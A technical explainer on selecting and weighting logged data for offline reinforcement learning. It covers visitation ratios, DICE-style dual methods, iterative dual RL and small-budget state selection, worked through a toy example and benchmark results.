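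Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem. H-go, X-go and C-go all have an advantage of exactly zero, because each is the only action in its state. A rule that kept only positive advantages would remove H and X, but also C and the reward of 10. A value-based learner would then have to guess the value of C. In a larger log, the same rule would discard states where the collectors already chose the best action every time.

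Some recent methods keep all the data and give the policy an input indicating how good each action was. Amin and colleagues object that advantage-weighted cloning discards or heavily downweights much of the log, and train their robot policy on all of it with an extra input that marks high-advantage actions. *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance* (2026) uses the numerical advantage instead of a binary label. It notes that some earlier methods set the input to a fixed high advantage at run time, which could be beyond any in the training data. Conditioning on advantage retains examples of poor actions, but each state still appears in training as often as it was visited during data collection.

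Advantages can't separate the states the optimal policy visits from those it doesn't. Xu and colleagues argue that this matters most when the logged data is mostly poor and the policy is a neural network. The network produces similar outputs for similar states, so training on good actions from states the optimal policy never visits can affect the network's actions in states the optimal policy does visit.

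## Weighting and filtering by the visitation ratio

Unlike an advantage, the visitation ratio is zero for a good action in a state that the optimal policy never reaches. In the example log, the ratio is 5.6 for A-right, 11.1 for both B-go and C-go, and zero for the other four state-action pairs. Keeping only the transitions with a positive ratio leaves exactly the 12 on the optimal path.

Those figures were calculated using the known optimal policy. An analyst with only the log must estimate the ratios, but can do so without knowing the behaviour policy.

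### Visits into a state equal visits out

The estimate has to describe visits that some policy could actually make. A *flow constraint* on each state ensures this by requiring that visits into the state equal visits out of it:

$$\sum_a d(s,a) = \gamma\sum_{x,b} d(x,b)\,P(s|x,b) + (1-\gamma)\,d_0(s).$$

The left side sums the visits to $s$ over its actions. The first term on the right counts arrivals from other states, where action $b$ in state $x$ leads to $s$ with probability $P(s|x,b)$. The second counts episodes that start in $s$, where $d_0$ is the distribution of starting states.

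In the example, these constraints exclude H. If we don't discount, and count visits as shares of a three-step episode, A receives a share of 1/3 from the start. The share that goes right at A must equal the share that leaves B, and the share that goes on from B must equal the share that leaves C. H is neither a start nor the next state of any transition, so its share is zero and its reward of 12 can't add to the total. Of the remaining routes, the one through C earns 10 and the one through X earns 2. Maximising the total reward $\sum d(s,a)\,r(s,a)$ under the flow constraints is a linear programme, and *AlberDICE* (2023) notes that its solution is the optimal policy's visitation distribution.

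The constraints do not include the behaviour policy. Lim and Yoo (2026), in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism*, explain that replacing $d$ with the ratio times the data distribution leaves the ratio as the only unknown. The logged transitions provide samples of the rest. *DualDICE* (2019) used this to estimate the ratio for a given policy from a log whose behaviour policy was unknown. The log can also combine data from several behaviour policies. *Bellman Calibration for Marginalized Importance Weighting in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the data distribution of pooled trajectories to be the average over all the logged time points.

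These estimators still require a known target policy. In data selection, the target is the optimal policy, which is unknown, so the calculation must use the rewards.

### An objective that uses only logged transitions

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, set out the derivation for a method called OptiDICE. (DICE stands for distribution correction estimation.) It starts from the linear programme and adds a penalty for moving away from the data:

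$$\max_{d\ge 0}\;\sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\,r(s,a) - \alpha\sum_{s,a} d^{D}(s,a)\,f\!\left(\frac{d(s,a)}{d^{D}(s,a)}\right)\quad\text{subject to the flow constraints.}$$

Here $f$ is a convex function that is lowest when the ratio is 1, such as $f(x) = (x-1)^2$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Nobody can impose the flow constraints directly on a large problem, because there is one for every state. The derivation therefore gives each state a multiplier $V(s)$, which acts as a price on any imbalance between visits in and visits out. Let $\bar V_0$ be the average of $V$ over the starting states, and let $\mathbb{E}_D$ be an average over the logged transitions. Writing $w = d/d^{D}$ and collecting the terms that belong to each transition gives

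$$\min_V \max_{w\ge 0}\;(1-\gamma)\,\bar V_0 + \mathbb{E}_{D}\big[w(s,a)\,e(s,a) - \alpha f(w(s,a))\big],$$

$$e(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')] - V(s).$$

The quantity $e$ looks like an advantage estimated from state values. For fixed $V$, each ratio appears only in its own term, so we can maximise over it separately. Setting the derivative to zero gives $f'(w) = e/\alpha$, and since a ratio can't be negative,

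$$w(s,a) = \max\!\left(0,\,(f')^{-1}\!\left(\frac{e(s,a)}{\alpha}\right)\right).$$

With the squared penalty this is $\max(0,\,1 + e/2\alpha)$, so any transition with $e$ at or below $-2\alpha$ gets a ratio of exactly zero. Substituting the formula back leaves a minimisation over $V$ alone:

$$\min_V\;(1-\gamma)\,\bar V_0 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\!\left[f_0^{*}\!\left(\frac{e(s,a)}{\alpha}\right)\right],\qquad f_0^{*}(y) = \max_{x\ge 0}\,\big(xy - f(x)\big).$$

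This is the *dual* of the original problem. Evaluating it requires logged transitions and a sample of starting states. Because it never uses the value of an unlogged action, it removes the main source of extrapolation error.

In the example, $\alpha = 0.1$, there is no discounting, and 1/3 of episodes start at A. One solution is $V(A) = 5.04$, $V(B) = 5.96$, $V(C) = 7.98$, $V(X) = 3$ and $V(H) = 13$.

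| Pair | Calculation of $e$ | $e$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-right | 0 + 5.96 − 5.04 | 0.91 | 5.6 |
| B-go | 0 + 7.98 − 5.96 | 2.02 | 11.1 |
| C-go | 10 − 7.98 | 2.02 | 11.1 |
| A-left | 0 + 3 − 5.04 | −2.04 | 0 |
| B-stop | 0 − 5.96 | −5.96 | 0 |
| X-go | 2 − 3 | −1 | 0 |
| H-go | 12 − 13 | −1 | 0 |

The ratios match the true ones because the penalty is weak. Above an $\alpha$ of about 0.15, the solution starts to include the route through X. At $\alpha = 0.5$, its policy goes right at A with probability only 0.39, and removing transitions with a zero ratio discards H-go and B-stop but keeps all 48 transitions on the left-hand route. The method estimates the ratio for a *regularised* optimal policy, which stays closer to the data than the true optimum does.

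### Which states count as starts

In the solution above, $V(H)$ could be any number from 12.2 upwards. H has no share of the starts and no logged transition leads there, so no term in the dual objective grows with $V(H)$, and a high $V(H)$ makes the ratio of H-go zero. If H counts as a start, the objective gains such a term, and the minimisation lowers $V(H)$ until the ratio of H-go is large enough to balance the flow.

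An analyst might reasonably treat the first state of every logged episode as a start. In the example, 37 of the 67 starts are then at H. The ratio of H-go rises to 0.8, the ratios on the optimal path fall to 3.9, 7.9 and 7.9, and the filter keeps 49 transitions instead of 12. If the analyst treats every logged state as a start, the filter also keeps X-go. It then keeps 73 transitions, the same ones as a rule that keeps the best logged action in each state.

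A common shortcut has a similar effect. Xu and colleagues replace the term for the starting states using the identity

$$(1-\gamma)\,\bar V_0 = \mathbb{E}_{D}\big[V(s) - \gamma V(s')\big],$$

which holds when the log has the behaviour policy's visitation distribution from the task's own starts. In effect, it infers the starts by subtracting logged arrivals at a state from logged departures. Without discounting, the example log has 30 more departures than arrivals at A and 37 more at H, so the shortcut restores H. It is safer to supply a separate list of genuine starting states, even a short one.

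### Density-ratio weighting

Hong, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Uniform Sampling*, took a different approach to unknown starts. They argue that logs often begin episodes in arbitrary places, so the first states can't be trusted. The starting distribution enters the flow constraint with a factor of $1-\gamma$, which vanishes if rewards are undiscounted. Their method, *density-ratio weighting*, therefore sets $\gamma = 1$ and trains a weighting function to maximise

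$$\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[w(s,a)\,r(s,a) - \lambda_F\big(w(s') - w(s,a)\big)^2\Big] - \lambda_K\,D_{KL}(D_w\|D).$$

The first term is the average reward in the reweighted data. The second penalises a transition whose weight differs from the weight $w(s')$ of the state it leads to, as a stand-in for the flow constraint. The third limits how far the reweighted data $D_w$ can move from the original, so that the weights don't concentrate on a few rare transitions.

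On the optimal path in the example, the true ratios incur no penalty. A-right and state B both have a ratio of 5.6, and B-go and state C both have a ratio of 11.1. However, when several logged routes merge at a state, its correct weight is an average over the transitions into it, so even the correct weights incur a penalty.

Leaving out the starts also means the penalty places no limit on H's weight, because H never appears as a next state. H-go earns 12 per step, while the optimal path averages 3.3, so the objective rewards putting weight on H, and only the third term limits that weight.

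Hong and colleagues trained the weights alongside CQL, IQL and TD3+BC and applied them to both the value and the policy parts of each learner's objective. They used 72 mixtures of random data with medium or expert data. On 32 mixtures whose episodes began in similar states, density-ratio weighting beat uniform sampling, but it beat trajectory-advantage weighting only when it started from the trajectory-advantage weights. On eight smaller logs of 50,000 transitions, density-ratio weighting clearly helped CQL but only matched trajectory-advantage weighting with IQL and TD3+BC.

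The gains were clearest on the 32 mixtures with varied starts and episode lengths, where both versions beat all the alternatives. Trajectory-advantage weighting is meant to correct for lucky starts, but it had limited success on these mixtures. Hong and colleagues attribute this to logged episodes being cut short, which leads to poor estimates of each start's average return. Density-ratio weighting doesn't need complete episodes, but it has no theoretical guarantee, and the researchers left open how much violations of the flow constraint matter.

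### Why the usual update learns only the action ratio

Methods that minimise the dual directly have often done worse than ordinary value-based learners on large problems. In the dual, $V$ appears twice in each $e$, as $V(s')$ and as $-V(s)$, and the two gradients can work against each other. Most recent methods use a *semi-gradient*, which ignores the gradient through $V(s')$. They fit a separate Q-function to $r + \gamma V(s')$ and then solve

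$$\min_V\;\mathbb{E}_{D}\!\left[V(s) + \alpha f_0^{*}\!\left(\frac{Q(s,a)-V(s)}{\alpha}\right)\right].$$

In random environments, the Q-function also avoids the bias that comes from applying the nonlinear function $f_0^{*}$ to a single sampled next state, because it averages over possible next states first.

Xu and colleagues show that this change alters what the method learns, and Kim and colleagues proved the same result independently. In the original dual, setting the derivative with respect to $V(s)$ to zero gives

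$$\gamma\sum_{x,b} w(x,b)\,d^{D}(x,b)\,P(s|x,b) + (1-\gamma)\,d_0(s) - \sum_a w(s,a)\,d^{D}(s,a) = 0,$$

which is the flow constraint again. The first term, the arrivals from other states, comes entirely from the gradient through $V(s')$. The semi-gradient version has no such term, and its condition is

$$d^{D}(s) - \sum_a w(s,a)\,d^{D}(s,a) = 0,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \sum_a \pi_\beta(a|s)\,w(s,a) = 1.$$

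The weights now average 1 in every logged state, whether or not the optimal policy goes there, so they are action ratios. The semi-gradient version also replaces the starting states with all the logged states, but Kim and colleagues show that this replacement doesn't cause the problem. With the full gradient, it would still give a valid flow from different starting states.

In the example with a weak penalty, the action ratios are 5 for A-right, 2 for B-go, and 1 for each of C-go, X-go and H-go. States H and X receive 61% of the total weight. A tabular clone would still learn the optimal path, but training on H and X could interfere with a neural network's choices along that path.

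### Recovering the visitation ratio

Xu and colleagues propose *iterative dual RL*, which keeps the stable semi-gradient update and adds a second stage. The visitation ratio is the product of a state ratio $w(s)$ and the action ratio $w(a|s)$. The action ratios found in the first stage define a policy, and the flow constraint determines how often that policy visits each state.

In the example, A has a start share of 0.333 and makes up 0.30 of the log, so its state ratio is 1.11. Multiplying by the action ratio of 5 gives 5.6 for A-right. A-right makes up 0.06 of the log, so it carries a share of 5.6 × 0.06 ≈ 0.333 to B. B is also 0.06 of the log, so its state ratio is 5.6, and multiplying by its action ratio of 2 gives 11.1 for B-go. The same share reaches C, which is 0.03 of the log, so C-go also gets 11.1. Nothing reaches X or H, so their ratios are zero.

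On a real log, the second stage learns another function $U(s)$, the multiplier for the new flow problem. The state ratio is then

$$w(s) = \max\!\Big(0,\,(f')^{-1}\big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\beta}[\,y\,]\big)\Big),\qquad y = w(a|s)\big(\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[U(s')] - U(s)\big).$$

The average over the behaviour policy's actions is hard to estimate directly because, when states are continuous, each state usually appears in the data with only one action. Xu and colleagues instead fit a network $W(s)$ to minimise the average of $f(W(s)) - y\,W(s)$ over logged transitions. At the minimum, $f'(W(s))$ equals the average of $y$ at $s$, so $W(s)$ equals the quantity in the formula. Each $y$ is computed from a single transition, and the method doesn't require the behaviour policy's probabilities.

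Kim and colleagues developed a closely related second stage and tested its accuracy by using the ratios to predict the returns of trained policies on three D4RL robots. With action ratios alone, the root-mean-square error was 90.6 on Hopper, 87.6 on HalfCheetah and 111.6 on Walker2d. With recovered visitation ratios, it fell to 20.7, 26.4 and 9.2. DualDICE had errors of 58.1, 162.8 and 20.5.

*Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness* (van der Laan and Kallus, 2026) presents a newer estimator that could fill the same role. It starts from a guess at the ratios, carries it one step forward through the logged transitions, fits new ratios to the result and repeats. The procedure provably converges, up to approximation and sampling error, when the function class can represent the true ratios. It doesn't need the Bellman completeness that many guarantees for Q-functions assume.

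### Removing transitions in rounds

Even exact ratios from the second stage describe the regularised policy, which the bad data still influence. Iterative dual RL reduces that influence by running both stages, deleting every transition with a ratio of zero, and starting again on what remains:

$$D_{k+1} = \{(s,a,r,s') \in D_k : w_k(s,a) > 0\}.$$

After the last round, the method trains a policy by behaviour cloning on the remaining data, weighting each transition by its final ratio. On D4RL, Xu and colleagues used two rounds of a million training steps each, split equally between the action ratios and the state ratios.

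We can apply this to the example with $\alpha = 0.5$ and A as the only start. The first round removes the 37 H-go and three B-stop transitions, leaving 60. In the second round, the probability of going right at A rises from 0.39 to 0.58 because fewer of the remaining transitions count against that route. But every ratio is now positive, so further rounds remove nothing and the 48 transitions on the left-hand route stay.

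Xu and colleagues prove that the value of the data never falls from one round to the next. Their proof assumes that each round uses the previous round's reweighted distribution as its data. The filter only approximates this, because it resets the data it keeps to equal weight. If the second round in the example used the first round's weights, its policy would always go right and the left-hand route would disappear.

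The proof also requires the original log to obey the flow constraint from the task's real starts, which the example log doesn't. The log's average reward per transition is 5.2, mostly from H. The optimal path averages only 3.3 per step, so correct filtering lowers the average.

### Fragmentation

The second stage matters more for deleting data than for weighting it. Deleting a transition can leave the one before it without a successor, so the next round's Bellman backup relies on a guessed value. Xu and colleagues call the result a *fragmented* dataset and report that learners tend to overestimate the missing values.

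In a table with exact action ratios, filtering can't remove every action from a state, because the ratios average 1 in each state. It can when states are continuous and each appears only once. Suppose a robot takes a good step into an awkward position, and the only action logged from there is a bad one. A network trained on similar positions may estimate that action's value to be below the state's value and give it a ratio of zero. The filter then keeps the good step but removes the step that follows it.

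The flow constraint links the two transitions. If the step into the position has a positive visitation ratio, the position receives visits, so some logged action from it must also have a positive ratio. Filtering by an exact visitation ratio therefore keeps both transitions or drops both. A learned ratio satisfies the constraint only approximately, so some fragmentation may remain.

### Evidence for iterative dual RL

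The idea came from an experiment that had an unfair advantage because it used expert data. Xu and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish an expert's transitions from those in an ordinary log. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of each and assigns a transition the probability $c$ of being the expert's, then $c/(1-c)$ estimates the expert's visitation frequency divided by the log's. The researchers cloned a policy from the ordinary log, weighting transitions by this ratio and dropping those below a threshold. On average, this beat strong offline learners on locomotion, AntMaze and Kitchen (tasks in which a robot arm operates objects in a simulated kitchen). The method is unnecessary for anyone with enough expert data to train the classifier, but the experiment shows that simple cloning can work well with the right ratios.

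The next test used no expert data. A random policy collected 500 transitions in a gridworld by moving up, down, left or right, and the researchers cloned a policy from the filtered data. The cloned policy outputs a single continuous direction, so it averages over conflicting examples, and bad transitions left after filtering make it visibly worse. Filtering by action ratio kept transitions far from the best route and produced a poor policy. When the researchers filtered by visitation ratio instead, two rounds narrowed the data to a near-optimal route.

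On D4RL, the full method averaged 90.8 across nine locomotion datasets, while ReBRAC, the strongest listed competitor there, averaged 88.3. The results are more informative for two altered versions of the method, one that stops after a single round and one that filters by action ratio. The table also includes SQL, an earlier semi-gradient method that weights actions but deletes no data.

| Method | Locomotion | AntMaze | Kitchen |
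|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative dual RL, two rounds | 90.8 | 80.3 | 74.8 |
| One round only | 73.2 | 68.8 | 70.5 |
| Filtering by action ratio | 56.8 | 51.3 | 67.8 |
| SQL, no filtering | 83.2 | 71.8 | 72.1 |

Filtering by action ratio did far worse than SQL, which suggests that the harm comes from deleting data rather than from the action weights. This fits the fragmentation explanation. The one-round version also did slightly worse than SQL on all three groups, so correct visitation ratios alone don't explain the final scores, and the gain comes from the second round. But SQL's figures come from its own paper, and differences in implementation could account for part of the gap.

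Xu and colleagues also mixed expert and random locomotion data into logs of a million transitions, of which 1%, 5% or 10% came from the expert. With three rounds, their method did better than plain cloning, trajectory-advantage weighting, and density-ratio weighting that started from the trajectory-advantage weights. These logs suit a filter because the good transitions are few and clearly different from the rest. Hong and colleagues had tested earlier methods and found that cloning with learned ratios did worse than ordinary offline learners, even when the log contained plenty of expert data.

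### Few effective examples and missing ones

Large ratios shrink the effective amount of data, just as strong episode weights do. For weights on any scale, the *effective sample size* is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

In the example, the six A-right transitions each have a weight of 5.6, and the other six on the path each have a weight of 11.1. The weights sum to 100 and their squares to 926, so the effective size is 10,000/926, or about 10.8 out of 100. The random error of an average over the weighted log would be about three times that of an unweighted average over 100 transitions. The effective size can't fall below $N$ divided by the largest ratio, which is 100/11.1, or about 9, in this example. This bound connects the effective size to the concentrability coefficient.

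The loss would be much worse if we weighted whole trajectories by the product of their action ratios. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support*, show that when the steps are independent and alike, the average squared weight is the one-step figure raised to the power of the number of steps. A figure of 1.2 per step becomes about 83 million after 100 steps. Visitation ratios avoid this multiplication because they compare how often each state and action occurs, whatever path led there, but they have to be estimated from the flow constraint. *Free Everywhere, Exact on Trees* (2026) points out that online methods such as PPO avoid this estimation by setting the state ratio to 1. That is reasonable when each new policy stays close to the one that collected the data, but this isn't guaranteed when the data come from an old log.

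Chen and colleagues distinguish thin overlap, which only increases the variance, from missing support, where the ratio doesn't exist and more data of the same kind can't help. Without the C-go transitions, the exact solution for the example would switch to the 48 transitions through X, and the ratios would not show that a better route exists. A neural network might instead assign a high value to C and keep the route to C.

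Deletion also makes errors permanent, since later rounds use only the data that remain. If a route has 100 steps that each appear once in the log, and each round wrongly removes each step with an independent probability of 1%, the whole route remains after one round with probability 0.37 and after two with probability 0.13. Repeated visits and generalisation make this less severe in practice, but it is still sensible to keep the original log and give doubtful transitions a small weight instead of removing them.

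Even correct removals have a cost, because the remaining data may be purer but too few. Xu and colleagues express the trade-off in a bound on the loss from cloning, of order

$$\frac{S H^2}{N_{\text{kept}} + N_{\text{removed}}/\max_s w(s)},$$

for $S$ states and episodes of $H$ steps. A purer set raises the value of the behaviour that the policy copies, while a smaller $N_{\text{kept}}$ makes the copy less accurate. In the example, the denominator is 12 + 88/11.1, or about 20. That is generous, because the removed transitions no longer contribute to the cloning. Xu and colleagues list poor generalisation on small logs as a limitation, along with the extra training time.

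Kim and colleagues also object that weighted cloning gives the policy no guidance in states where the visitation ratio is zero for every action. They think this partly explains why semi-gradient methods, which always keep some action in each state, do better than OptiDICE on large problems. In their tests on small random tasks, where a table can represent every state, the two kinds of method performed about equally well once tuned. A strict visitation filter also removes examples of how to recover from mistakes.

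### Good actions in the wrong states, and corrupted data

Sometimes every logged action is good but the states occur in the wrong proportions, as when cameras in different rooms record an expert at different rates. A relabelled log is similar. Seo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction*, address this case without any rewards. Their method, DrilDICE, looks for the visitation distribution on which the current clone makes the largest errors, subject to the flow constraint and a penalty for leaving the data. It then trains the clone on that distribution:

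$$\min_\pi\max_d\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d}[\text{cloning error at }s] - \alpha D_f(d\|d^{D}).$$

Replacing the reward with the cloning error in the derivation above yields the same kind of ratio. Without the flow constraint, the worst case could put all the weight on a single state, even one that no policy would reach. The penalty limits how far the weighted distribution moves from the data, because moving too far lowers the effective number of examples. Seo and colleagues report better results than existing methods under several kinds of skewed sampling. Their weights favour states where the cloning error is high, so they complement the optimal policy's visitation ratio but don't estimate it.

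In *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning*, Pandian and Baheri (2025) deal with logs corrupted by faults or attackers. They assume a small set of verified clean trajectories and train a classifier to distinguish it from the main log, much as in the experiment with expert data. The classifier gives one weight to each whole trajectory, so it can't weight the good half of a damaged episode more than the bad half. They limit the weights to between 0.001 and 2.

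The guarantee depends on the upper limit placed on the weights. If a fraction $\kappa$ of the log is corrupt, the correct weight for a clean trajectory can be as high as $1/(1-\kappa)$. A limit of 2 therefore avoids introducing bias only if at most half the log is corrupt. If 80% is corrupt, the correct weight can reach 5.

In tests on four simulated robots, the method kept over 80% of its clean-data performance with up to 60% of trajectories corrupted, while the performance of plain cloning fell roughly in proportion to the corruption. The results at 100% corruption are harder to interpret, because the training log had no clean trajectories for the method to weight more heavily and the guarantee doesn't cover that case. On HalfCheetah with corrupted actions, the weighted clone still reportedly scored more than 10,000, against about 2,500 for plain cloning.

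### Ratios for many policies at once

The methods so far solve a new estimation problem for each task. Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning*, obtain ratios for a whole family of policies from one model trained in advance without rewards. The model represents each policy by a vector $z$. It learns features $B(s,a)$ of the logged pairs, and forward features $F(s_0,a_0,z)$ that predict where policy $z$ will go from a given start. The ratio for any policy in the family is then approximately

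$$w_z(s,a) \approx (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{s_0,a_0}\big[F(s_0,a_0,z)\big]^{\top}B(s,a),$$

where the average runs over the task's starting states and the policy's actions there. Once the model has this average, each further ratio takes only a dot product. For a new task, the researchers search for the $z$ with the highest estimated return, using the ratios to weight the logged rewards. They clip the ratios, penalise their variance and keep the search near its starting point.

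On 16 simulated control tasks, this raised the average return to 627.2, compared with 592.5 for the standard way of choosing $z$. On eight sets of navigation and manipulation tasks, average success rose only from 0.45 to 0.47, with large variation between runs. The method inherits any errors in the pretrained features, and it can't correct for behaviour that the log doesn't contain.

Asadulaev and colleagues used the ratios to choose a policy, not to select data. The ratios could also score the same log for several tasks, which would help an analyst deciding what to store before knowing every later use. They would suit weighting better than strict filtering, because the function that keeps them positive never outputs exactly zero.

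## Small budgets: choosing rare states and early steps

Sometimes an analyst can keep only a few hundred or a few thousand examples. Training on so few examples takes little compute, so the analyst can train many policies from one log. A learner that faces a series of tasks can also store a small set from each and rehearse it to avoid forgetting earlier tasks. The main methods for choosing such small sets are designed for behavioural cloning. They first replace every logged action with the action that a strong policy trained on the same log would take, so the analyst mostly has to choose which states to keep.

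### Data saturation

To see how much data a clone needs, Lei and colleagues trained policies on random subsets of the D4RL locomotion logs, most of them relabelled in this way. Policies trained on about 1% of a log reached half the performance of those trained on the full log, and 5% or less was enough to reach 90%. They call this early levelling-off *data saturation*. On the image-classification datasets CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, reaching the same two levels took about 4% and 20% of the data.

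The percentages depend partly on the size of the logs. Scores levelled off beyond roughly 10,000 examples, and the full logs had from hundreds of thousands to millions, so scores level off at a smaller percentage of a longer log. For comparison, 20% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images is also 10,000.

Below the plateau, a clone still scores much lower than one trained on the full log. With 1,024 random examples, clones scored 47.8 on Walker2d's medium-replay log and 32.2 on its medium-expert log. In the same group's distillation study, clones of the full relabelled logs scored 84.6 and 107.2. Careful selection can therefore help most with budgets between a few hundred and about 10,000 examples.

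Saturation doesn't carry over to learners that fit their own Q-function. In *CODS*, Shihab, Akter and colleagues (2026) trained TD3+BC, CQL and IQL on transitions with their original actions. Across 20 combinations of log and learner, the average score fell from 80.5 with nine-tenths of the log to 50.6 with a random tenth. On an AntMaze log, IQL's score fell from 72.6 to 16.7.

### Why a lower loss stops helping

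Lei and colleagues explain saturation by the difference between the states in the log and the states the optimal policy visits. Let $\ell(s)$ be the clone's error in state $s$, measured as the total variation distance between its action probabilities and the optimal policy's. (This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences, so it runs from 0 to 1.) For episodes of $T$ steps with rewards of size at most 1, the loss in return obeys

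$$|J(\hat\pi) - J(\pi^{*})| \;\le\; 2T^{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{*}}[\ell(s)].$$

The average here runs over the optimal policy's states, but training reduces the average over logged states. The two averages can differ by as much as

$$\left|\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{D}}[\ell(s)] - \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{*}}[\ell(s)]\right| \;\le\; 2\,D_{TV}(d^{D}, d^{*})\,\max_s \ell(s),$$

where $D_{TV}$ is the total variation distance between the two state distributions.

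In the example log, that distance is 0.61, because H and X make up 61% of the log and the optimal policy never visits them. A clone that chooses wrongly only at B has an average error of 0.06 over the logged states but 0.33 over the states the optimal policy visits. A neural network could also lower its average loss by fitting H and X more closely, without increasing its return from A.

The experiments partly support this account. On expert logs, where the two policies visit similar states, a lower loss over the full log went with a clearly higher return. The link was much weaker on the medium-replay, medium and medium-expert logs. Expert logs also saturated more slowly.

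However, only the expert logs kept their original actions. The other data was labelled with actions from a single trained network, which may be easier to learn from a few thousand examples, and the experiments don't separate this effect from state shift. The inequality is also only an upper bound, so it allows a mismatch between loss and return but doesn't predict one.

### How many examples to take from each time step

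An error early in an episode can spoil everything that follows, while an error at the last step affects only that step. If $\epsilon_t$ is the clone's average error on the states that the optimal policy visits at step $t$, the bound on the lost return becomes

$$|J(\hat\pi) - J(\pi^{*})| \;\le\; 2\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(T-t)\,\epsilon_t .$$

Suppose the subset contains $n_t$ examples from step $t$. Lei and colleagues bound the error at that step by an amount of order $\sqrt{C_t/n_t}$, where

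$$C_t = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{D}_t}\left[\left(\frac{d^{*}_t(s)}{d^{D}_t(s)}\right)^{2}\right]$$

measures the mismatch between the optimal policy's states and the logged states at step $t$. It equals 1 when they match. Dividing $n_t$ by $C_t$ gives roughly the effective sample size, so a mismatch of 4 makes 100 examples worth about 25.

With a total budget of $N$ examples, the task is to minimise $\sum_t (T-t)\sqrt{C_t/n_t}$ while the $n_t$ add up to $N$. At the best allocation, one more example must be equally useful at every step, or it would pay to move examples from one step to another. The benefit of one more example at step $t$ is the size of the derivative,

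$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(T-t)\,C_t^{1/2}\,n_t^{-3/2}.$$

Setting this to the same constant at every step gives

$$n_t \;\propto\; \left((T-t)^{2}\,C_t\right)^{1/3}.$$

In a 1,000-step episode with constant mismatch, step 0 gets about 1.59 ($2^{2/3}$) times as many examples as step 500, and the first half of the episode gets about 69% of the budget. If the mismatch is four times as large at step 500 as at step 0, the two steps get equal numbers. If it is ten times as large, step 500 gets 36% more than step 0.

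Whether to prefer early steps therefore depends on how fast the mismatch grows, which is hard to estimate from a log. Lei and colleagues expect the mismatch to grow over time as the behaviour policy drifts from the optimal policy's path. They nevertheless assume that the factor $T-t$ matters more, so they take fewer examples from later steps, and the number falls more slowly as $t$ increases.

In the example log, the mismatch is 2.2 at the first step, where 37 of the 67 states are H, and 5 at the second, where six of the 30 states are B. At the third step it is 1, because every episode that lasts that long is at C. The formula then allocates examples to the three steps in the proportions 2.7 : 2.7 : 1, so the first step gets no more than the second.

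The formula is a rough guide for other reasons too. With 1,024 examples, 1,000 steps and constant mismatch, it assigns 1.7 examples to step 0. The bound then guarantees, with 95% probability, only that the error is below 1.47, which is uninformative because the error can't exceed 1. The derivation also treats each step as a separate learning problem, whereas a running robot passes through similar states at steps 300 and 700, and one network learns from both. Finally, the derivation uses a bound meant for a policy fixed in advance, but the policy here is trained on the same examples used to measure its error.

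The weight $T-t$ comes from a worst-case analysis, and cloning can do better or worse than that. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) bounds how far a clone's episodes differ from the expert's when the clone is trained by maximising the log-probability of a deterministic expert's actions. The bound depends on the number of demonstrated episodes and candidate policies, but not on episode length. It requires complete expert episodes, which a log from another policy doesn't provide. But *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) reports that errors can compound exponentially in continuous control, which would make the early steps matter even more.

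### Stepwise Dual Ranking, line by line

Within each time step, the best states to keep are those that the optimal policy visits often and the log contains rarely. Lei and colleagues use the Q-value as a stand-in for the optimal policy's visits, without estimating those visits or the flow constraints that determine them. They measure how rare a state is by its density in the whole log, ignoring the time step to save computation.

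The algorithm has five steps.

1. Train Cal-QL on the log to get a strong policy and its Q-function.
2. Replace the action in each logged state with the strong policy's action.
3. Estimate the density of every logged state.
4. At each time step $t$, compute a cut $\alpha_t = 0.2\tanh(t/100)$. Put a state in the candidate pool if its Q-value is at or above the $\alpha_t$ quantile for that step and its density is at or below the $1-\alpha_t$ quantile.
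5. Draw the final subset at random from the pool.

The cut starts near zero, reaches 15% at step 100 and 19% at step 200, and then stays just below 20%. At any step, the method therefore drops at most the least valuable fifth and the most common fifth of the states, then chooses at random from the rest. This makes it much closer to random choice than to top-Q selection.

The method also favours early steps only mildly. If value and density are unrelated and every episode has 1,000 steps, the pool contains about 66% of the log. The first 100 steps make up 12.6% of the pool, compared with 10% of the log. Late in an episode, the method keeps about 64% of the states at each step, so step 0 supplies 1.56 times as many candidates as step 500. The formula with constant mismatch gives a similar ratio, 1.59. For step 900, the formula's ratio is 4.6, while the method's is still 1.56.

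The paper's prose describes a different cut, which keeps states in the top $\alpha_t$ by value and the bottom $1-\alpha_t$ by density. Since $\alpha_t$ starts near zero, that rule would keep almost no states from the start of an episode, which is the opposite of what the allocation formula implies. Lei and colleagues also write that lowering the maximum cut makes the pool larger. That is true of the algorithm but not of the rule in the prose, so the algorithm is probably what they intended.

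Ranking value and density separately is more robust than dividing one by the other. A small error in a very low density changes the quotient a lot, but it may not move the state past a quantile. The quotient also depends on where zero falls on the reward scale. If every Q-value is negative, as in a task that gives a negative reward for each step, dividing by a small density makes the result more negative and puts rare states at the bottom, which separate ranking avoids.

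### The ablation over six budgets

Lei and colleagues compared versions of the method on nine locomotion logs, using six budgets that doubled from 256 to 8,192 examples. The table shows averages over all the logs and budgets.

| Selection rule | Average score |
|---|---|
| Random | 38.3 |
| Value divided by density, with a cut that grows over time | 40.1 |
| Separate ranks, with the same cut at every step | 40.8 |
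| Separate ranks, with a cut that grows over time (full method) | 42.8 |

The paper prints 41.8 for separate ranks with a constant cut, but the nine scores behind that figure average 40.8.

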